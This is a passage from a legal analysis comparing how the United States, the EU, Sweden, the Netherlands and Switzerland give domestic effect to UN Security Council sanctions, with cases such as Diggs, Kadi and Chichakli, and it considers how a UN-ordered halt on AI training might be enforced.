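In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs on the preliminary question of whether they could sue. The government's side argued that the embargo was too unlikely to succeed for its weakening to harm anyone in particular. The court answered that UN action was the only hope for people in the plaintiffs' position, and that a member state that undermined the embargo injured them personally.

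They lost on the merits. They accepted that Congress can override a treaty, but argued that it had not quite done so here. The amendment allowed the President to keep the embargo if he also banned chrome from communist countries or took chrome off the list of strategic materials. They asked the court to make him do one or the other, because American courts try to read statutes consistently with treaties. Judge McGowan replied that a court could not force such foreign policy and defence decisions on a President. In any case, every member of Congress had known what the vote was about. The amendment's purpose was to detach the country from the boycott "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings", and Congress was entitled to do that.

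The plaintiffs also argued that the Charter is more binding than an ordinary treaty, so Congress could escape a Council decision only by leaving the UN. The court found no evidence that the United States had joined on those terms. Its ruling concerns only domestic law and did not remove the country's duty to the UN. The judges said openly that the amendment made the United States a treaty violator.

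### The repair of 1977

Congress took more than five years to close the gap. The House defeated a repeal bill in the 1975–76 session, and a Senate proposal of April 1976 did not become law. On 18 March 1977 Congress added a sentence to section 5 under which executive orders applying UN measures against Southern Rhodesia "may be enforced, notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". President Jimmy Carter issued a new order the same day.

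The 1977 law did more than undo the Byrd Amendment, because Rhodesian chrome could also arrive inside finished steel. Importers of steel mill products containing chromium had to present a certificate from the government of the producing country stating that none of the chromium was Rhodesian. Customs could not release the goods without one unless an exemption applied. The law also let the President suspend these changes if that would help negotiations towards majority rule.

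The added sentence protects only the Rhodesia orders. Congress did not provide that UN sanctions prevail over any later statute unless that statute expressly says otherwise, so a rider on another bill could still reopen a trade that the UN has banned. Congress intervened again in August 1979, ordering an end to the Rhodesia sanctions by 15 November unless the President reported that ending them was against the national interest. Carter revoked the sanctions on 16 December. The passages on Rhodesian chromium are still in the US Code.

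The episode points to a weakness that an AI halt would share. Because the United States has a veto, it will have agreed to any halt the Council orders, but it may not still agree five years later. An industry that wants an exemption needs only a majority in Congress and a President who signs the bill.

### Seal furs and *Diggs v. Richardson*

When the executive ignores a resolution, private parties have little chance of enforcing it. The Namibia case mentioned in the first section, in which Diggs was also the lead plaintiff, arose from the fur trade. South Africa was occupying Namibia unlawfully, and resolution 301 of 1971 called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might "entrench" its hold on the territory. Commerce Department officials nevertheless travelled to South Africa in 1973 and 1974 to discuss the Namibian seal harvest, because an American company, Fouke, wanted permission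 to import the furs. The State Department had warned in writing that approving the imports would violate US international obligations.

In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), the D.C. Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that the resolution was binding, but still dismissed the suit. It held that the resolution was not self-executing, meaning that judges could not apply it without an implementing law. The judges looked at whom the text addressed and how precise it was. The text was addressed to governments and concerned diplomacy, and "entrench" was not a standard that American courts were used to applying.

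Part of this reasoning depends on how the resolution was drafted, so a resolution with exact limits would remove one objection. The court expressly left open whether Article 25 of the Charter could ever make a resolution self-executing, and noted that the State Department had not claimed that resolution 301 was. A future government might claim that a resolution on an AI halt is self-executing, but a government willing to claim that could issue an order under section 5 instead. Whether a resolution is self-executing therefore matters most when the executive is unwilling to act, which is also when a court is least likely to intervene.

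### The second statute that presidents cite

Most modern orders that carry out UN sanctions also rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977. Clinton's diamond order cited both statutes, as did President George W. Bush's 2001 order on Liberia's part in the diamond trade.

IEEPA requires the President to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, and to declare a national emergency. The President may then take any of nine listed actions, including to "block", "regulate", "nullify" or "prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Section 5 lists only three actions, and "block" is not one of them, so IEEPA gives a firmer basis for freezing assets.

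The President can also impose sanctions without the UN. President George H. W. Bush blocked Iraqi government property on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait and four days before the Security Council imposed sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 2* (2019) lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as authority for that first order and includes the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 among the statutes used for the Iraq orders. By citing both, a President can go further than a resolution requires and keep the sanctions after the UN lifts its own. President Bill Clinton told Congress that his Sierra Leone measures were "mandated in part" by the resolution (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), which suggests that he did not base all of them on it. President Ronald Reagan was even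 more cautious in his 1985 order on South Africa, which cited ten statutes.

The 1945 Act remains useful because it needs no emergency. The Rwanda arms order relied on section 5 and two export statutes, without IEEPA.

Section 5 also lacks IEEPA's exemptions. The most important one for AI bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films, recordings and artworks, in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, are informational material too. The exemption does not cover certain exports that the government controls on security grounds, and in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on AI models. If the Council had ordered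 a halt, the government could answer that section 5 applies despite IEEPA's exemption.

The Constitution limits both statutes. In July 2025 OFAC listed Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert, under an IEEPA order about the International Criminal Court. By June 2026 the case had reached the D.C. Circuit (2026), where a judge wrote about an injunction issued against the listing on free-speech grounds. An AI company that regards publishing its models as speech could raise a similar claim against an order under section 5.

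### What the tariff ruling changes

In 2025 President Donald Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every trading partner, which no President had done before. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) does not affect ordinary sanctions. Chief Justice Roberts read IEEPA's nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and he considered raising revenue different in kind. He gave Clinton's ban on Sierra Leone's diamonds as an example of what the Act allows, so the Court appears to approve of an order that carried out a UN resolution.

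The Justices agreed much less on how to read the Act when a President uses it in a new way. Roberts and two others applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for a power of extraordinary economic and political significance. He refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and he found it telling that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the words and saw no need for the doctrine. The three dissenters would not have applied it to a foreign affairs statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the passages on major questions are therefore not binding.

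A ban on AI training would be easier to defend than the tariffs were, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in IEEPA. Barring foreign customers from renting American computing power would be close to what IEEPA has always supported. Banning an American company's own training run would be harder to defend. The government would have to find a foreign interest in the property, perhaps through foreign investors or leased equipment, and then persuade the Court that Congress meant such a weak link to justify controlling a whole domestic industry. Roberts's points about novelty and economic stakes would count against the government.

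The British judges in *Ahmed* had a similar concern about general words, but they were protecting individual rights, while Roberts was protecting the powers of Congress. Under his approach, the remedy is therefore a clearer statute.

### From the UN list to the American one

Suppose that Corvane Trading, the fictional shipping agent from earlier sections, also has an account in New York. The UN listing immediately freezes its London account but not the one in New York. For that, OFAC must first decide that Corvane meets the criteria in an American executive order, such as one on support for terrorism, and add it to the list of Specially Designated Nationals. OFAC may already have listed Corvane on its own evidence. If not, it may do so the same day as the UN, months later, or not at all.

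President George W. Bush's July 2004 order on Liberia relied on both IEEPA and the 1945 Act, but it froze the property of 28 people named in its own annex rather than of whoever was on a UN list. The annex included the former president Charles Taylor, members of his family and the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout. The order also let the Treasury add anyone acting for them.

In April 2005 OFAC used that power against Richard Chichakli, after its own investigation concluded that he was acting on Bout's behalf. It did not claim that he had ever dealt directly with Taylor's government. Chichakli could not use his American assets without a licence. OFAC granted more than fifteen of his applications, for purposes such as buying food and clothing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Chichakli v. Trump* (2017), which some databases list under President Obama's name.

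Chichakli spent more than a decade in court. A federal appeals court upheld his designation in 2008. The D.C. Circuit (2015) would not let him reopen that question, but it sent his other claims back to the district court, including one about how OFAC had handled his licence applications. In November 2015 Obama ended the Liberia emergency, and OFAC took Chichakli off its list. The district court dismissed the case in March 2017, and that October the D.C. Circuit (2017) held that his removal from the list had made the remaining claims moot.

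Section 5 played almost no part in the dispute. When it described the powers behind the order, the district court quoted IEEPA at length and mentioned the 1945 Act only alongside it. OpenJurist's copy of the U.S. Code lists only 15 court decisions that apply section 5, the latest being the March 2017 ruling. American judges have therefore said little about the section's scope. They have tended to ask whether OFAC followed American law. A finding that it did not would release the money even if the UN still listed the owner, a prospect Hany Youssef did not have in Britain after 2020.

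Chichakli got his property back without winning his case. OFAC sent him instructions for retrieving it and told him that its regulations did not provide for an inventory of what it had blocked.

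## The European Union: regulations, interim freezes and the Kadi judgments

The European Union needs agreement among its 27 governments before it can carry out a new UN sanctions regime, whereas a US Treasury official can freeze a UN-listed person's assets by adding a name to an American list. Once adopted, the EU law binds every bank in the EU without a vote in any national parliament. The EU is not a member of the UN, but because its member states carry out UN sanctions through it, EU courts can review UN listings. This review is stricter than any now available to a listed person in Britain.

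### A decision, then a regulation

Under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU Council adopts decisions that set the Union's position on a foreign policy matter. A decision to create a sanctions regime needs unanimity, so any government can block it or abstain and let the others go ahead. The decision binds the member states but creates no duties for banks or exporters.

For asset freezes and most trade bans, the EU Council then adopts a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The regulation needs only a qualified majority. The Council votes on a joint proposal from the High Representative, who runs EU foreign policy, and the European Commission, the EU's executive. It must inform the European Parliament but does not need its consent.

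The two steps need not cause delay. On 24 March 2025, ministers adopted both a decision on Haiti and the regulation based on it, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/608* (2025). Member states provide what the regulation lacks, such as penalties and licensing offices. In Sweden, the National Board of Trade and the Inspectorate of Strategic Products normally decide on exceptions to export embargoes, according to Sweden's 2026 entry in CAHDI's database.

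Agreeing on a text is the slow part, as the early sanctions on the Taliban and Al-Qaida showed. Resolution 1267 required states to freeze Taliban funds from 14 November 1999. The EU agreed a common position a day later but adopted no regulation until 14 February 2000, three months after the freeze should have begun. Resolution 1333 of December 2000 extended the freeze to Usama bin Laden and his associates, and the EU took 77 days to follow. When the Security Council allowed exceptions for food, rent and legal fees in December 2002, the EU took 97 days to write them into its own law. These dates appear in the European Court of Justice's *Kadi v Council & Commission* (2008). The EU can move faster when it has an old text to revive, as it did within days for Iran in September 2025.

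### What stays with the member states

EU regulations do not cover everything the Security Council orders. Member states control who enters their territory, and they implement travel bans themselves. Sweden reports that it has never needed a new law to impose a travel ban since it joined the EU, because its immigration rules already cover such bans. Austria's 2006 entry for CAHDI also lists arms embargoes among the measures that rest on national law.

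Article 215 would also limit an AI halt because it covers only economic relations with countries outside the EU and measures against particular people, companies and groups. A ban on renting processors to laboratories abroad would fit, but a general ban on training large models inside the EU is hard to describe as either. For such a ban, the EU would probably need ordinary legislation, which requires the European Parliament's agreement. The EU's AI Act was passed this way and took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

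The EU has stretched its sanctions powers before. In 2002 its treaties provided for sanctions against countries but did not mention individuals with no link to a government. To freeze the assets of Al-Qaida's supporters, the EU Council combined two sanctions articles with a fallback article, meant for treaty aims that no other article gave it the power to pursue. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia on the UN's Al-Qaida list, argued that this exceeded the EU's powers. The Court upheld the combination in 2008, and the member states have since amended the treaties so that Article 215 covers individuals. An EU lawyer drafting an AI halt might try something similar, but companies would have a serious argument against it.

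### How a new name reaches the EU list

The EU's Al-Qaida regulation freezes the funds of anyone "designated by the Sanctions Committee and listed in Annex I". A person has to meet both conditions, whereas the British regulations require only the UN listing.

The EU's Al-Qaida regulation lets the Commission add names to its annex without a new decision by ministers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/819* (2026), published on 1 April 2026, added two Iraqi men whom the UN had listed on 26 March. A director-general signed it on the Commission President's behalf, and it took effect the day it was published. It was the 355th amendment to the Al-Qaida regulation. The 101st dates from November 2008, so the Commission has made about fifteen a year since then.

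For other regimes the EU Council has kept this power and must adopt each update itself. Five cases give an idea of the delay:

| Target | UN listing | EU listing | Days | EU body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yassin Abdullah Kadi (Al-Qaida list) | 17 October 2001 | 19 October 2001 | 2 | Commission |
| Al Barakaat (Al-Qaida list) | 9 November 2001 | 12 November 2001 | 3 | Commission |
| Abdikadir Mohamed Abdikadir (Al-Shabaab list) | 21 May 2024 | 17 June 2024 | 27 | EU Council |
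| Gran Grif and Viv Ansanm (Haiti list) | 8 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 21 | EU Council |
| Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata Al-Jaburi (Al-Qaida list) | 26 March 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 6 | Commission |

*Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1576* (Council of the European Union, 2025) gives the dates for the Haitian gangs. The UN date for Abdikadir, a senior figure in the Somali group Al-Shabaab, comes from *Security Council Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee Adds Three Entries to Its Sanctions List* (United Nations, 2024). His EU date comes from a regulation of the Council of the European Union (2024).

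Five cases are too few to establish an average, but it makes sense that an official's signature is quicker than a decision by ministers. The Commission was fastest in 2001, when it copied names from the UN without giving reasons, a practice the Court later condemned. On these figures, Corvane Trading, the fictional shipping agent from earlier sections, would have between two days and almost four weeks to empty an account in a member state with no interim freeze.

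### Sweden's interim freezes

Sweden closed most of this gap with the interim freezes described in the first section. An amendment to its old sanctions act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1996:95) om vissa internationella sanktioner* (2023), introduced the power, and section 20 of the 2025 act keeps it.

The financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, froze Abdikadir's assets on 23 May 2024, two days after the UN listing and 25 days before the EU acted (*Interimistiskt beslut om frysning*, 2024). The UN listed the Haitian gang leader Luckson Elan on Friday 27 September 2024, and Finansinspektionen froze his assets the following Monday (Finansinspektionen, 2024). In October 2025 it used the same power to freeze the assets of 24 people and 22 organisations on the restored Iran list (*Interimistiskt beslut om frysning*, 2025).

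The decision on Al-Jaburi, Finansinspektionen's *Interimistiskt beslut om frysning* (2026), came one day after the UN listing. Its legal reasoning is short. The conditions in section 20 were met because the committee had ordered a freeze and the EU had a regulation in place but had not yet added the name to it. The regulator did not consider whether Al-Jaburi had managed money for ISIL, and the act gives it no power to refuse if it has doubts.

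A listed person has three weeks after receiving the decision to appeal to the administrative court in Stockholm. In Al-Jaburi's case, EU measures replaced the Swedish freeze after five days. Few appeals could produce a ruling in that time, so the main chance for review comes later, in the EU courts. In the meantime, the Swedish government, or an authority it chooses, can grant exceptions.

According to Finansinspektionen's *International sanctions*, an interim freeze prohibits people from using the assets or providing more. An ordinary breach, if deliberate or grossly negligent, is punishable by up to three years in prison. The 2025 act also requires 17 public bodies, including the tax agency and the coastguard, to report suspected offences to the police or prosecutors.

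### Sweden's reserve decree

If the EU does not act, the Swedish government can use the decree described in the first section. Under the 2025 act, published in Svensk författningssamling, the government first decrees that the act applies to a particular UN decision, and parliament has to approve that decree. The government can then set out the detailed prohibitions without a separate vote. The prohibitions override existing contracts unless the government decides otherwise.

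The power is broader in some respects than its British and American counterparts, because it covers Security Council recommendations as well as binding decisions and the act does not require a foreign party to be involved. If the Council ordered an AI halt, the Swedish government could probably ban a domestic training run immediately, with criminal penalties already in place, and parliament would vote within about three months. The government may impose only the prohibitions and duties set out in the UN text, so a vaguely worded halt would give it little to enforce. The act does not cover an order from a new treaty body outside the UN and the EU.

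Sweden requires its government to repeal the rules "as soon as possible" once the UN measure ends. An EU regulation with an expiry date lapses without action by Sweden. Practice elsewhere in the EU has varied. Austria told CAHDI in 2006 that, as a rule, it had to take legal action to end sanctions the Security Council had not renewed. It also said that EU regulations needed no further national step, and it described no interim freeze. The Netherlands uses ministerial orders under its Sanctions Act of 1977, one of which led to the Dutch Supreme Court case described at the end of this section.

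### Kadi's first case

The Commission froze Kadi's funds in October 2001, two days after the UN listed him. In November it froze the funds of the Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in Spånga, Stockholm. The EU gave neither of them any evidence. Kadi sued in December 2001, and in 2005 the Court of First Instance, then the lower EU court, dismissed his claim and the foundation's.

Its reasoning would have protected every EU act that faithfully copied a UN list. In the judges' view, reviewing the regulation would in effect mean reviewing the Security Council, because the resolution left the EU no discretion. They thought they could check only for breaches of *jus cogens*, a small set of rules that bind every state and allow no exceptions, and they found none.

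On appeal, the British government argued that even this was too much. In its view, Articles 25, 48 and 103 of the UN Charter together protected states from any claim based on EU law when they acted to maintain peace, and took precedence even over the EU's constitutional principles. France, the Netherlands and the EU Council also rejected any review of Security Council resolutions. The Commission would have allowed review only if a resolution broke *jus cogens* or went beyond the UN's purposes.

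On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice rejected these arguments. It accepted that it could not review a Security Council resolution but held that it could review the EU regulation that carried one out. Annulling the regulation would not affect the resolution's place in international law. The court added that the Charter leaves UN members "a free choice among the various possible models" for giving effect to resolutions at home, so it does not rule out a model that includes judicial review.

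The Court also held that even if the UN Charter bound the EU like one of the EU's own international agreements, it would rank above ordinary regulations but below the EU treaties and the fundamental rights they protect. This makes the ruling harder to reverse than *Ahmed*, the British judgment of 2010, because EU ministers cannot override a fundamental right by drafting a clearer regulation, whereas the British Parliament could authorise automatic freezes in a clearly worded statute.

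The Commission also argued that the UN's own procedures gave listed people enough protection. The European Court of Justice (2008) replied that removal from the list was still a diplomatic process. A listed person could submit a request, but only a government could argue for removal, and every committee member had a veto. The committee did not have to disclose its evidence or explain a refusal.

### Freeze first, explain afterwards

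The Court found that the EU had breached Kadi's right to defend himself and his right to an effective remedy. It accepted that the EU need not warn or hear anyone before a first listing, because an asset freeze depends on surprise. But the EU must give its reasons when it lists the person, or as quickly as possible afterwards, so that the person can respond and go to court. If evidence is secret, judges must find ways to protect it while still reviewing the listing.

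The Court took the same approach to the property claim. It said that freezing the money of people linked to Al-Qaida could be justified, even when it did them serious harm. But Kadi's funds had been frozen for almost seven years, and the regulation did not guarantee him a chance to put his case, so the Court found the restriction on his property unjustified.

According to the European Court of Justice's press summary, *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (2008), the Court kept the freeze in force for up to three months to let the EU correct its mistakes. It feared that Kadi and Al Barakaat might otherwise move their money before a new freeze, and noted that their listings might yet prove justified. The EU treaties expressly let the Court preserve the effects of an act it annuls. In *Ahmed*, the British Supreme Court refused the Treasury a shorter delay because it considered the orders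 void from the start.

The European solution seems better for emergency measures because the government can keep the freeze while it repairs the procedure by a known deadline. However, the person who won the case still has their assets frozen in the meantime.

### Kadi's second case

On 21 October 2008 the chairman of the sanctions committee released a summary of its reasons for listing Kadi. The summary described him as a founding trustee of the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity the committee linked to Al-Qaida, and as the employer of a man who allegedly had agreements with bin Laden. The EU passed the summary to Kadi and considered his reply. On 28 November, five days before the three-month deadline, the Commission listed him again.

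Kadi sued again and won in September 2010 in the General Court, as the lower court was now called. The Commission, the EU Council and Britain appealed with the support of twelve other member states (European Court of Justice, *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re*, 2013). The governments had to defend a listing for which they had given reasons but no proof.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013. According to its press summary, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), the EU needs evidence to substantiate a person's involvement in terrorism. *Commission v. Kadi*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that most of the reasons for listing Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer. They failed because nobody produced information or evidence to support them after he disputed them.

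The EU authorities have to show that their reasons for a listing are sound, and the listed person does not have to prove innocence. One reason can be enough if it is specific, supported by evidence and serious enough to justify the freeze. This review is much fuller than the check for arbitrariness that the European Court of Human Rights later required in *Al-Dulimi*.

The EU often does not hold the evidence behind a listing. The state that proposed the name may have relied on its intelligence services, which may refuse to share what they know with officials in Brussels, let alone a court. The Commission then has to defend a decision it did not make, using a summary written for publication. A court can therefore strike down an EU freeze years after it lawfully took effect, because the EU cannot produce the evidence.

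This problem would be smaller for a general AI halt. A court reviewing a ban on all training runs above a stated size would ask whether the ban was proportionate, which would require evidence about the danger but not proof of what each company had done. If the Security Council instead listed individual laboratories for breaking the halt, the *Kadi* standard would apply to each of them.

### The UN Ombudsperson

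The UN had begun to improve its procedures before the first *Kadi* judgment. In 2006 the Security Council created a "focal point", an office where listed people could request removal, and in June 2008 it told the committee to publish summaries of its reasons for listing people. On 17 December 2009, fifteen months after the judgment, resolution 1904 added an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list. After the judgment, European governments needed a UN procedure that they could defend before their own judges, though the *Kadi* litigation was not the only pressure on the Council.

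The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, discusses the case with the person who wants to be removed, and sends the committee a full report. At first the committee used the report only to help it reach its usual decision by consensus. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member opposes it or one of them takes the matter to the Security Council. A single government can no longer keep someone on the list just by objecting in the committee. The office serves only people on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list.

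Kadi used the new procedure, and the committee removed him from its list in October 2012. The Court gave its final judgment nine months later anyway. It still did not accept the UN process as a substitute for a court, because the Ombudsperson cannot declare that a listing was unlawful.

The EU's notices to newly listed people now reflect the reforms in both New York and Luxembourg. One example is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice for the attention of Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata Al-Jaburi* (2026), published on 1 April 2026. Al-Jaburi may ask the Ombudsperson to have his UN listing reconsidered. He may also ask the Commission for its reasons and send comments, which it must consider, or challenge the freeze in the General Court. He can apply to a national authority for access to his money for living costs. All of these steps come after the freeze, as the Court allowed in 2008.

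### Does this review put states in breach of the Charter?

Many international lawyers were uneasy about the *Kadi* judgments. *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P*, a case note in *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*, interprets the first judgment as placing the EU's core rights above its member states' obligations under the UN Charter. Article 25 of the Charter requires those states to impose the freezes the Security Council orders, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over their other treaties, including the EU's own. If the Court permanently annulled a freeze, all 27 member states could be in breach of the Charter at once. A national freeze in its place would probably face the same objections.

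The Court's answer about the free choice of models does not fully meet this objection. Even if a state can choose how to carry out a resolution, it must still do so, and it cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach of international law. The objection seems correct as a matter of international law, and the Court, which decided only what EU law requires, did not really deny it.

In practice, the Kadi judgments never forced EU member states to breach the UN resolution. The 2008 judgment found Kadi's freeze unlawful but left it in place for three months, and the Commission renewed it in that time. The General Court annulled the renewed freeze in 2010, but the annulment did not take effect while the appeals were pending. Kadi's assets in the EU therefore stayed frozen for eleven years, until the UN removed him from its list in 2012. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals only after that.

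Because the judges were cautious about timing, governments avoided an open breach, and the risk of one gave them a reason to press for reform at the UN. It is less clear what would happen if the Security Council refused to remove a person from its sanctions list and the EU had no evidence against them. Hany Youssef's case in Britain suggests that such a deadlock can last for years.

### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

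Whereas Kadi challenged a precise UN instruction that the EU had copied, the Netherlands lost a case over a vague one whose details it had filled in itself. Security Council resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, required states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranian nationals that could contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or to delivery systems for nuclear weapons, but it did not list any courses, laboratories or people. States could take the necessary measures in accordance with their own law, according to the Dutch opinion article *Alle Iraniers worden over een kam geschoren* on sanderterphuis.nl.

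The Dutch government amended its Iran sanctions order to bar everyone with Iranian nationality from five nuclear sites, including the research reactors at Delft and Petten and the power station at Borssele, and from certain parts of master's degrees at technical universities. The education minister could grant exemptions. According to the site Kernenergie in Nederland, a group of Iranian students sued the state, and the district court in The Hague found a breach of the ban on discrimination in Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

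That ruling came on 3 February 2010. The appeal court upheld it on 26 April 2011, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, and the state appealed again. The Dutch Supreme Court also ruled for the students on 14 December 2012, according to the official gazette, Staatscourant (2013).

Article 103 of the Charter puts Security Council decisions above the Covenant only where a state cannot obey both. It does not justify the Dutch rule, because the resolution required the Netherlands to prevent a certain kind of training, and the government could do that without excluding a whole nationality. British judges had found a similar fault in the Terrorism Order, where the Treasury added its own test of suspicion to a UN duty.

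The government's next step supports this reading. On 13 November 2013, the foreign minister sent parliament a revised order that makes no distinction by nationality (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2013). It serves the same purpose as the old order, but anyone who wants access to the sensitive knowledge, including a Dutch student, now needs an exemption. The revision came nearly seven years after the resolution and eleven months after the Supreme Court's ruling.

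Of the sanctions covered so far, this one is perhaps the closest to an AI halt, because it restricted research and teaching instead of money or goods. A Security Council resolution that required states to "prevent" dangerous AI work would leave each government to decide which projects and researchers to stop. Some governments would probably choose a crude but easy test, such as a researcher's nationality, and lose in court.

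## Switzerland: UN lists that apply at once

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has adopted changes to UN sanctions lists automatically since March 2016, with no Swiss decision on each name. Swiss banks' duty to freeze the money of two Iraqi men, for example, began six days before the EU added the men to its Al-Qaida list on 1 April 2026. A standing law can hardly work faster, but this rule covers only names. It also leaves a listed person with no Swiss decision to challenge, which matters because the European Court of Human Rights has twice ruled against Switzerland over how it applied UN sanctions.

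### From amended annexes to automatic adoption

The legal basis for Swiss sanctions is the Embargo Act, formally the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Implementation of International Sanctions* (2002). It lets the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, issue ordinances to carry out sanctions ordered by the UN, the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners. Parliament does not vote on these ordinances, but the Federal Council must report to Parliament on how it uses the Act.

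Each sanctions regime has its own ordinance, and before 2016 Swiss officials had to amend the ordinance's annex of names whenever the UN changed its list. Article 16 of the Act allows the economics department to do this without going back to the full cabinet. The department amended the Al-Qaida annex on 10 March 2014, and the change took effect two days later, according to VQF (2014). But the full process, starting from the UN listing, could take weeks. In the two cases that later reached the European Court of Human Rights, Switzerland took 21 days in 2001 and 16 days in 2004 to follow the UN listings.

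Switzerland automatically adopts any list that the UN Security Council or the competent committee issues or updates. The Federal Council introduced this rule on 4 March 2016 by inserting the same short article into the existing ordinances, and it came into force at six o'clock that evening. Fifteen ordinances contained names from UN lists at the time, according to Baker McKenzie. On 7 March a committee changed the list for the Central African Republic, and two days later a notice passed on by VQF (2016) described the change as directly applicable.

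### The listing of 26 March 2026

The two Iraqis were Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata Al-Jaburi and Abd El Hamid Salim Ibrahim Brukan Al-Khatouni. The Al-Qaida committee approved their entries on a Thursday. *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced the first, and a second UN Security Council press release announced the other.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen gegenüber bestimmten Personen, Gruppen, Unternehmen und Organisationen* (2025), which replaced the Al-Qaida ordinance of 2000, already contained the prohibitions that applied to the men. Article 3 froze any money they had in Switzerland, including cryptocurrency, as well as the assets of companies they controlled and of people acting on their behalf. Article 4 barred the men from entering the country. Any bank that held their money had to report its value at once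 to the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), which enforces most sanctions.

SECO updated its public database, SESAM, on the Friday (see the first section). VQF reminded financial intermediaries that they still had to meet their duties under money-laundering law after reporting an account to SECO.

The committee changed the list again on Monday 30 March. The change bound Swiss banks that day, and SECO updated SESAM on Tuesday, according to VQF (2026). The economics department also amended an annex to the Ukraine ordinance, which does not come from the UN, that Tuesday. This amendment was to take effect at 11 pm on 1 April (VQF, 2026). SESAM therefore includes some names to which sanctions applied before they were listed there, and others to which sanctions apply only from a time set by the department.

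### How people learn of the names

Switzerland publishes its laws in two official collections, one chronological and one arranged by subject, but neither includes the names on the UN list. Instead, the annex to the 2025 ordinance has a note explaining that it corresponds to the UN list, and another that SECO normally updates SESAM one working day after the UN gives notice. Footnotes give the list's web address and a postal address in Bern for requesting a printout. The Federal Council had left names out of the collections even before 2016, for example in its *Mesures à l'encontre du Burundi* (2015).

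A committee decision made in the afternoon in New York takes effect in the evening in Zurich, after SECO's staff have gone home. A bank clerk who pays out a listed person's money that night without knowing of the listing should not face prison, because the Embargo Act reserves prison for people who break an ordinance deliberately, with a maximum of one year, or five in serious cases. But the Act also punishes negligence with a fine of up to 100,000 francs. Whether the clerk was negligent would depend on how closely a bank ought to watch the UN's website overnight.

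Courts have rarely had to decide this question. In *Judicial Control of Security Council Decisions*, a draft report for an association of international lawyers, Wolfrum noted that nobody required to carry out sanctions seemed to have sued over them. The cases came from the people on the lists. Perhaps banks have not complained because they check lists routinely and their supervisors forward the changes. A rule that changed overnight without domestic publication would be much harder to defend if it bound the general public.

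Like Swiss law, British law refers directly to the UN list, but Switzerland's neighbor Liechtenstein used a slower method. It put the names in its own law, so it needed a government act in 2016 to replace the whole annex of UN names in its North Korea ordinance.

An official notice does not always make clear which kind of system a bank is in. *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2026), a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, repeated the UN's announcement of a listing on 26 March without adding whether, or from when, the freeze bound anyone in Malta.

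### Seventy-seven days for North Korea

On 2 March 2016, two days before the Federal Council adopted the automatic rule, the Security Council passed resolution 2270 in response to North Korean nuclear and missile tests. Switzerland put the resolution's new prohibitions into effect on 18 May, 77 days after it passed. The automatic rule did not help because it did not cover new measures.

According to the government's announcement, reproduced by Mondaq (2016), every export to North Korea now needed SECO's permission, and customs officers had to check the consignments. The ban on luxury goods now also covered snowmobiles and lead crystal. Swiss banks had until 2 June to close their North Korean branches and accounts. North Korean citizens could no longer take certain courses, such as advanced computer simulation and nuclear engineering. Putting these measures into effect took more than a list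 of names, and the Federal Council rewrote the whole ordinance.

Publication did not cause the delay. Baker McKenzie reported that the new ordinance took effect at 6 pm on the day the Federal Council adopted it. The Burundi ordinance had done the same the previous December under an extraordinary publication procedure. Since Swiss law already allows the Federal Council to bind the whole country within hours of a decision, the delay must have come from drafting and deciding. For an unfamiliar measure, preparing a text in advance would probably save more time than a quicker legal procedure.

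Parts of a UN resolution can apply in Switzerland immediately while others need action by the Federal Council. On 22 December 2017 the Security Council capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum and ordered countries to send North Korean workers home within 24 months. Switzerland also had to add 16 people and the North Korean defence ministry to its list, and those names applied immediately, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland tightens sanctions against North Korea*. The Federal Council still had to act on the cap and the order on workers, as it did for the restored measures against Iran in 2025.

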